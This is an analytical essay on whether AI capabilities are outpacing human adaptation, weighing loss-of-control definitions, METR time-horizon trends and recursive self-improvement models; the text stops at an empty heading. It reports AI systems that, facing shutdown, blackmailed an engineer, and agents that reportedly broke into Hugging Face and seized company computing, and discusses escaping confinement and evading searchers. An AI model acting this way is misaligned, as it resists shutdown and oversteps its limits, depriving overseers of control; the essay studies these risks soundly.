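# Whether AI Is Outpacing Human Adaptation, and What the Claim "We Have Already Lost" Assumes

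## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is outpacing human adaptation holds that AI systems gain abilities faster than people and institutions can respond, so humans will permanently lose control of the technology. Some supporters say this loss has already happened. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, as shown in tests or in use. *Adaptation* is any change that people, firms, governments or technical defenders make to reduce the harm from a new capability or secure its benefit. The *response time* is the time from the capability's appearance until an adequate response is in place. For example, a bank adapts when it rewrites its identity checks because software can now imitate a customer's voice. If the new checks start working a year after the imitations became convincing, the bank's response time is one year.

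Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, put the claim in terms of two thresholds in a podcast conversation that Gardels quotes in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (Noema, July 2026). At the "loss-of-control transition", AI systems can achieve their objectives whether or not people share them, and humans no longer have a say in what happens. An earlier transition, which is harder to notice, comes when the time left before loss of control is less than the time needed to solve the control problem, which means finding a dependable way to keep such systems under human direction. "Most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point," Russell said.

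He gave no names or numbers, and people who discuss AI control with Stuart Russell are not a random sample, so the remark is best taken as a report of opinion in his circle. The podcast's host, Gilman, dates the recording to June 2026 in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. The year's best-known incident came in July, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the remark was not a reaction to it.

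Write A for the time left until AI reaches the loss-of-control level, and C for the time people still need to solve the control problem. Russell's earlier transition has happened once

A < C.

If dangerous systems are five years away and a solution is eight years away (both numbers are invented), the inequality holds and the solution arrives three years late.

If the two events have fixed dates, say 2031 and 2034, each passing year shortens both A and C by one year, so A < C is true in all years or in none, and no point is ever passed. For the inequality to change, at least one of the two times must depend on what people do. C might mean the time a solution will take on the present course, with present budgets and priorities. In that case A < C means that humanity is behind, and a larger effort could reverse it. Or C might mean the time the greatest feasible effort would take if it began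 today. If that is four years, it stays at four years however long people put off starting, while A shrinks. Once A falls below four years, people have missed the deadline, unless somebody can make A longer. Russell's words fit both interpretations. He added that company researchers tell him they are "not really even working on it", which suggests that C is long partly by choice.

The idea of a missed deadline is older than his remark. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people should plan around the *point of no return* rather than the day an AI seizes power. After that point, people can no longer do much to prevent a loss of control, even if the loss itself comes years later. He sketched three ways of passing it while humans still hold every office. He also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about climate change, where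 effects lag so far behind their causes that the time to focus on is when action still works. Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose their influence over several years, and that this loss might already have begun.

A point of no return also depends on who is acting and what they can do. Villagers below a cracking dam may still have time to leave even if they can no longer save the dam. Kokotajlo defined his date by the influence of "AI risk reducers", a small group of researchers and advocates. A government that can close data centres might reach its point of no return much later.

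### Losing control and failing to adapt

Experts disagree about what counts as loss of control, and whether it could already have happened depends partly on the definition. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly established in 2025, says people have lost control of an AI system acting on its own when they can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt it. This definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's September announcement of the panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The International AI Safety Report, written by a different group of experts, adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions and finds that they differ on this condition. The European Union's code of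 practice for AI developers is among those that allow for the possibility of recovery.

Suppose operators become unable to direct a group of AI agents and shut them down four days later. This is a four-day loss of control under the UN panel's wording, but not a loss of control under the Safety Report's. The claim that humanity has lost control, or will lose it, needs the stronger definition of *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people have no dependable way to restore it.

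The claim also depends on whose control is meant, and over what. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They infer that one group can lose control while another keeps it, and that a loss at a low level can leave control at a higher level intact. For example, a town whose water company lets an AI system schedule its pumps has given up some control over the pumps, but it has not lost control of its water if the council can still dismiss the company and run the pumps by hand.

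Much of what people mean when they say society cannot keep up belongs at these lower levels. In its *Preliminary Report* of July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the risk of displaced workers, and dozens of governance instruments whose real-world effect hardly anyone measures. The panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas the World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet a billion users, and that traditional policymaking has not kept pace. Some of these failures to adapt are grave, since the panel also links chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes to documented deaths. But a legislature can still pass a fraud law three years late, even though people were left exposed in the meantime.

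In November 2026 Russell described a slow way of losing control, which NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* reports alongside a fast one in which machines treat humans as a threat and attack. In the slow version, office workers teach AI systems to do their jobs, employers dismiss them, and the same thing happens in governments and universities. People's own abilities then decay from disuse, making them even more dependent on AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly contrasts crossing a single threshold with gradually losing control. If the gradual account is right, late laws and lost jobs could be early stages of a loss of control, and we would need to find out whether people could still take the work back if they wanted to.

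### Three meanings of "already lost"

Someone who says "we have already lost" may mean that humanity has already lost control of AI, a claim that observation can settle. Russell came close to it in November 2026 when he said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. His example, in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, was that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. An episode like this is evidence about one company over a few days. Showing that humanity has lost control would require evidence of AI systems that keep running despite a determined and coordinated attempt to stop them.

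The claim can also mean that the loss is still ahead but can no longer be prevented. Counting incidents cannot establish this, because it depends on what would happen if people tried everything still open to them. Someone defending the claim has to explain why every available measure would fail or come too late, so a single measure that would work is enough to refute it. The series *Have we already lost?* (2026), written from inside the AI safety community, asks the question in this sense and answers no.

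The mildest meaning is that humanity is behind in a race whose outcome could still change. The evidence for this is a forecast for each of A and C, assuming that everyone carries on as now. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, was describing such a race in July when he said that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Russell probably was too, since people can interrupt a process and he said in February that we "seem to be in the process, today, of losing control", according to NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*.

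Being behind does not even show that present controls are inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between capability and control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand and stop them. If the first grows faster than the second, G widens. That is all that follows. The existing safeguards may have margin to spare, as a car's brakes can improve more slowly than its engine and still stop the car. The reverse also holds: a gap that has not moved in years may have been unsafe all along. Nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, and the two authors offer G as shorthand, not as something to calculate.

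People easily switch between these meanings. According to the headline of Gardels's article, AI is already in the loss-of-control transition, but in the passage he quotes, Russell describes only the earlier transition as past.

### The five premises

To get from "AI is improving faster than we adapt" to "we will lose control for good", someone has to accept five further statements.

- *Speed*: AI will soon reach a level at which it could escape human control. A system would be at that level if it could find flaws in the software that confines it and copy itself to computers its operators do not know about. It would not have to outdo humans at everything.
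- *Lag*: the means of keeping control will take longer to develop than that level of AI. Imagine that researchers need eight years to build a test that shows how a model will behave when it has no reason to expect scrutiny, and the model that makes the test necessary arrives in five.
- *Conflict*: AI systems at that level would act against human interests if nobody controlled them. The usual reason given is *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. Russell's example, in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, comes from experiments in which systems facing shutdown went through the responsible engineer's email, found wrongdoing and blackmailed him.
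- *No slowing*: nobody can or will delay AI development long enough to close the gap. Russell describes a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all stopped. A chief executive who held back the next model until the control problem was solved would, he says, be fired by the investors.
- *Permanence*: control, once lost, could not be regained. Russell imagines AI systems that have taken over the internet, so that people could switch them off only by shutting it down, at a cost of tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps millions of lives. Regaining control would be physically possible in this case, and the price might still deter everyone from trying.

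The speed premise makes A small, the lag premise makes C large, and the no-slowing premise means that nobody adds to A. Together they imply Russell's inequality, so a solution comes too late. They don't establish that the AI systems will do anything bad with the opportunity, or that the result will last. The other two premises supply those claims. The UN panel's list of conditions for losing control is shorter. An AI system has to be pursuing something people didn't intend, be capable enough to act on it, and work in a setting that doesn't prevent this. All three could be present in one company on a single afternoon. The claim about humanity's future is broader, largely because it also requires the no-slowing and permanence premises.

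If the speed premise is false, control may still be as hard as Russell thinks, but researchers have decades to work on it, and the argument only supports funding their work. If the lag premise is false, working controls will be in place by the time highly capable systems arrive. Criminals could still misuse the systems and workers could still lose their jobs, but those concerns rest on separate evidence.

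Without the conflict premise, people might lose control yet come to little harm, just as airline passengers have no control over the autopilot. Opinions differ on how reassuring that is. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives and prospers. They also caution against picturing the conflict as hatred. A system might seek resources or continued operation merely because these help with its task, though not every capable system necessarily would.

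If the no-slowing premise is false, a delay of D years changes the inequality to A + D < C, which is no longer true if the delay is long enough. Humanity could then be behind without having lost. A joint statement reproduced in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this position. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world currently lacks the tools to set a common pace. They conclude that society may need the option to buy time, which suggests they think the premise could change.

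If the permanence premise is false, the disaster would eventually end, though it could still be terrible. "Lost" would then mean what it means for a city that an army occupies and later gives up.

Since the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Loss of control could still be likely even if this figure is low, because it covers only one way that could happen. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes another, in which no system has to escape. AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to it and thereby lose control of the future. This version still needs a premise similar to the conflict premise, that a future outside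 human control would be bad by human values. The main objection AI Impacts lists is that people already own software far superior to them at particular tasks, and owning it does not generally seem to have made them less powerful.

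## How fast AI capabilities are growing

The most commonly cited evidence that AI capabilities are growing quickly is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. The chart plots the *time horizon* of successive *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time, against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because models soon solve nearly everything in an ordinary benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, and nobody can compare 90% on an old benchmark with 30% on a new one. Human working time gives both a common unit.

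According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model works unattended. METR also reports that when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For the 2025 study, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. A mid-length task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest take a working day or more. Professionals with about five years' experience on average were timed as they attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour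 and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

Models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. METR runs them as agents, giving them tools to run programs and edit files. Software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline. The probability p that a model completes a task of length t is

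p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. METR picks the h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. For example, a hypothetical model with h = 100 minutes and β = 0.86 has a 50% chance of succeeding on a 100-minute task, an 80% chance on a 20-minute task and a 20% chance on a 500-minute task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 20 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

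The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line here means exponential growth, and its slope gives the *doubling time*, the time the horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months.

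### From seven months to under four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two seconds. By early 2025, o3's horizon was 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months over this period, and found that growth seemed faster from 2024 onward.

In January 2026 METR published a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The yearly growth in the table is calculated from the doubling times.

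| Estimate | Doubling time (95% interval, where published) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

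The three January figures come from the same set of results, so the estimated pace depends heavily on the year the fit starts. The fit from 2024 uses fewer than a dozen models. November's figure falls between those from the 2023 and 2024 fits, which supports the faster pace but doesn't show that the pace is still rising.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets of tasks measure slightly different things.

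Estimates for single models are very uncertain. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model fails in order to find its upper limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Human completion times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because in Time Horizon 1.1 METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

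The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. But part of that growth rate may be unreliable too, because METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped that assumption, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

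This could account for some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, when frontier models were crossing the easy stretch. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. But growth stayed fast on the harder stretch. METR's January estimates are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is one doubling every 3.7 months. Two estimates with wide error bars are weak evidence, but the pace is consistent with the November figure.

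AI capabilities also grew faster in 2026 than the older trend predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that doubling at the 2019–2025 rate would have raised the frontier time horizon from about five hours to somewhat under 20 by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours by February, and Mythos Preview roughly 16 by May.

### Tests of judgment

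Until November, all of METR's tasks had results that software could check. Models may improve unusually fast at such tasks. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works well when a computer can check immediately whether an attempt succeeded. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where the answer may take months to emerge and experts may still disagree.

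The November update therefore included tasks that require judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of what AI systems can do. Its own researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results and a comment from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the tests, was not surprised by the outcome, and thought much more work was needed.

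Two tasks are a small sample, and METR's staff, who judged the work, have particular needs and tastes. A single round of tests also can't show how fast models are improving. Models were poor at long software tasks in 2023, too, and only repeated measurement showed how fast that was changing. Still, the models' failure at designing evaluations matters for the lag premise as well as for speed, because anyone who expects AI to help build the means of controlling AI is counting on models to do this sort of work.

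### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon measure uses one organisation's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, instead combines other people's tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index used nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Epoch stitches benchmarks together using models that have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an older model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, while a newer model has been tested only on the hard one and scores 60%. The older model's results show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty, so Epoch can place the newer model relative to models tested only on the easy one. Epoch fits all such comparisons at once, giving each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The expected score depends on the difference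 between the two numbers through an S-shaped curve much like METR's. Epoch infers difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR bases it on how long people take to do the tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores have risen for years, and faster since 2024, as in METR's data. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) equal four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months.

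The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since the rule comes from the same models that METR tested. Benchmarks also favour problems with checkable answers, so both measures could share a bias. The two measures sometimes disagree on individual models. Mythos Preview, which seemed to some observers to have broken METR's chart, was close to the existing trend on the ECI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's internal index in a study of whether AI is speeding up the company's research.

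### Unrealistic tasks and a small human sample

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He says the tasks are contrived and the human sample is "exceedingly small" and biased towards METR's peers.

METR's original paper had conceded much of the first complaint, and Witkin quotes its list of the tasks' limitations. Software can score every task, and none involves working with or against anyone else. Few involve a scarce resource or a penalty for mistakes. In a real job, an engineer who deletes a customer's records can't undo the damage with a correct second attempt.

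The human data are limited. People made 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute and succeeded in 286 of them, and 21 tasks had no human times. The times also depend heavily on who does the work. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software on the same repairs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer, largely because they didn't know the code. METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire. The measured times could also be too short, because METR counts only successful attempts, and some people who gave up on a hard task might have finished it after a long time.

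Errors like these affect the level of the trend far more than its slope. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would also be ten times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time is wrong only if the error changes with task length. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose task lengths are engineers' estimates, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. The estimates may have been too short for the easiest tasks, which would have made early models look worse than they were. The newest models' horizons depend on METR's own estimates for its longest tasks, so they could be affected by the same kind of error.

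To gauge realism, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though models' level of ability differs widely between them. It also found that models succeed substantially less often when the whole result has to be good enough than when it only has to pass automatic checks.

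Witkin is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't correspond to 16 hours of an experienced employee's work, but his conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the chart is too strong. Only an error that grew steadily with each generation of models could produce the trend without real improvement, and nobody has identified one large enough.

### The 50% bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model which fails half the time is unreliable, and that reliability has been the central problem with this kind of AI. He adds that the chart covers only software work. A model with a 16-hour horizon may be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

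GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, but many of its failures on tasks near that length were predictable rather than random. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency helps a user who has learned which jobs to give it.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes time horizons four to six times shorter but hardly changes how fast they grow. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%. If both keep growing at the same rate, models will reach any given task length at 80% success two to two and a half doublings after they reach it at 50%, a delay of seven to nine months at the November pace or 14 to 18 months at the older one.

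Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%, and METR has no measurements at 99%. To get them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers one way to estimate the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, so p = 2^(−t/h), where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is then about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's logistic curve, with the β from the example above, makes it about 200 times shorter. For a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would be 14 minutes or 5 minutes, respectively. The gap amounts to six to eight doublings, or about two years at the November pace. Marcus points out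 that nobody knows whether the curves at 95% or 99% will keep rising. METR expects them to, but it is extrapolating from 50% and 80%.

He also attributes much of the recent progress to added tools, such as programs that run and check the model's code, rather than to larger models. This distinction helps predict where progress will come from, but it matters less for the speed premise, which concerns what a model can do with its tools.

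### No true scale of capability

A more basic problem, Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is that AI capability has no scale on which every step is the same size, as every degree is on a Celsius thermometer. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving faster than it used to. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. As with IQ, modelling assumptions determine the size of the ECI's units. Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both the ECI and time horizons, may come from a fault the two measures share, in which case neither confirms the other.

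Whether AI progress is accelerating can depend on the scale we use. If four models released at equal intervals have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, progress is accelerating when counted in hours and steady when counted in doublings, and both counts are valid.

How fast AI seems to be improving can depend heavily on the measure used. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Over the same three years,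 METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Someone watching only perplexity would have concluded that progress had stopped. Mowshowitz attributes the gains of those years to later stages of training, which perplexity leaves out. Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into pieces, which complicates comparisons between companies.

Lewis's argument seriously weakens claims that AI progress is accelerating, or that capability is growing "faster" than adaptation in some common unit. It weakens the speed premise less, because whether a system can find a flaw in the software that confines it is a yes-or-no question that doesn't require a scale with equal steps.

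### Shorter horizons in real work

Naam thinks figures that Google and OpenAI have published on how agents perform in the companies' own research show the benchmarks to be badly misleading. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The ECI rule of thumb predicts horizons 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

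In its November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds the company's rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

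By these numbers, OpenAI's 50% horizon was around two hours in October. The best public models had by then long since passed 16 hours, the point at which METR stopped trusting its measurements. In September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company had announced an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It acknowledged in the same post that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

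Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. OpenAI's tasks arise within projects that its researchers know well, while METR's human times come from people new to the problem. METR had already found that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the project. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold and concludes that it can't explain a factor of 33, but his comparison uses horizons predicted from an index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That ratio is within the range METR found, but the true gap is likely to be larger because OpenAI's agents in October were probably more capable than Mythos Preview.

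His claim about slow growth is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results on longer tasks. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice that length. So the length of task they completed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Both findings can be true if agents are improving quickly on long tasks but still fail often enough on short ones to hold the 80% figure down. Researchers may also have learned over those months which tasks to give agents, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models.

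### What the measurements imply for the speed premise

None of these charts shows the level at which AI could escape human control. Kwa and colleagues came closest when they singled out a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, because they could not rule out that a system with that horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability. Reaching it from 16 hours would take 3.4 doublings, or one year at the November pace and two years at the older one. Dividing today's horizons by Naam's 33 adds five doublings, or another 18 months to three years.

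Most of the objections (slow contractors, tidy tasks and the 50% bar) concern the level of the trend, and exponential growth makes up even a large difference in level within a few years. Slower growth would cause a much longer delay. If horizons in unstructured work doubled every two years, those five extra doublings would take a decade. The similar trends on messier tasks and OpenAI's results on long tasks are evidence against growth that slow, but nobody has yet measured the trend for work that depends on judgment.

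Growth could also slow everywhere. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January revision, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it as quickly. The November estimate shows no slowdown, but a line fitted across several years of models would be late to show one.

Breaking out of a confined computer and copying files to another one are software tasks in which the system can tell at once whether it has succeeded. They resemble the work at which models are improving fastest, rather than the work at which models did poorly on METR's judgment tests. Low reliability is also less of an obstacle to these tasks. A system with an independent 50% chance on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, although extra attempts don't help with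 tasks at which a model always fails. Staying hidden for weeks from people searching for it is different because one mistake could end the attempt, and METR's tasks hardly ever penalize mistakes.

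## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Extending a trend line into next year assumes that whatever drives the trend will stay the same. That may be wrong for AI, because the companies that build it now use it in that work. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its developers finish the next model sooner. The next model is better at research, so it does more of the work on its successor, which arrives sooner still. This process is called *recursive self-improvement* when each generation of AI systems improves the next with little human work.

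The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each generation of AI researchers, though more capable than the last, would face harder problems. Progress speeds up only if the gain in ability outweighs the added difficulty.

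### A growth model of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency: S doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β),

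where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because many of them duplicate each other's work, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and has nothing to do with the β in METR's time-horizon curve. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast each time S doubles.

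While people do all the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers. Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

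growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up on its own when λ is greater than β, and slows when λ is smaller. If the two are equal, S grows at a steady exponential rate.

If λ = 1, β = 0.5 and the first doubling of S takes 12 months, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months, which is why this kind of growth is called an "explosion". Something would stop a real system long before then.

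If the two values are swapped, so that λ = 0.5 and β = 1, AI still does all the research, but the growth rate falls by a factor of 1.4 with each doubling. Successive doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months.

A runaway loop can start before AI research is fully automated. Suppose people still do part of the work, so that R rises in proportion to S^a, where a is 0 if better AI doesn't help research at all and 1 if research effort keeps pace with the software. Growth then speeds up when aλ is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, any a above 0.5 is enough. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

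### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which need chips. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system that does research, but they all have to share the same chips.

In a ten-day project, a researcher might spend five days writing code and analysing results and five waiting for a training run. If AI makes the researcher's own work 12 times faster, the project takes 5.4 days, so it goes a little less than twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below five days, because the training run would still take that long.

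In the growth model, this bottleneck lowers a. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other, a falls towards zero as AI researchers multiply and the supply of chips doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could weaken the loop in the same way, including training data, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and human judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.

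AI developers can work around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of given ability, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps less when an idea has to be tested at full size because it may work on small models but fail on large ones. An AI with better judgment could also waste fewer experiments. Revenue from AI can pay for more chips, but that feedback loop depends on factories and power stations, so it is likely to be much slower than one that depends on software.

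### How much progress comes from algorithms

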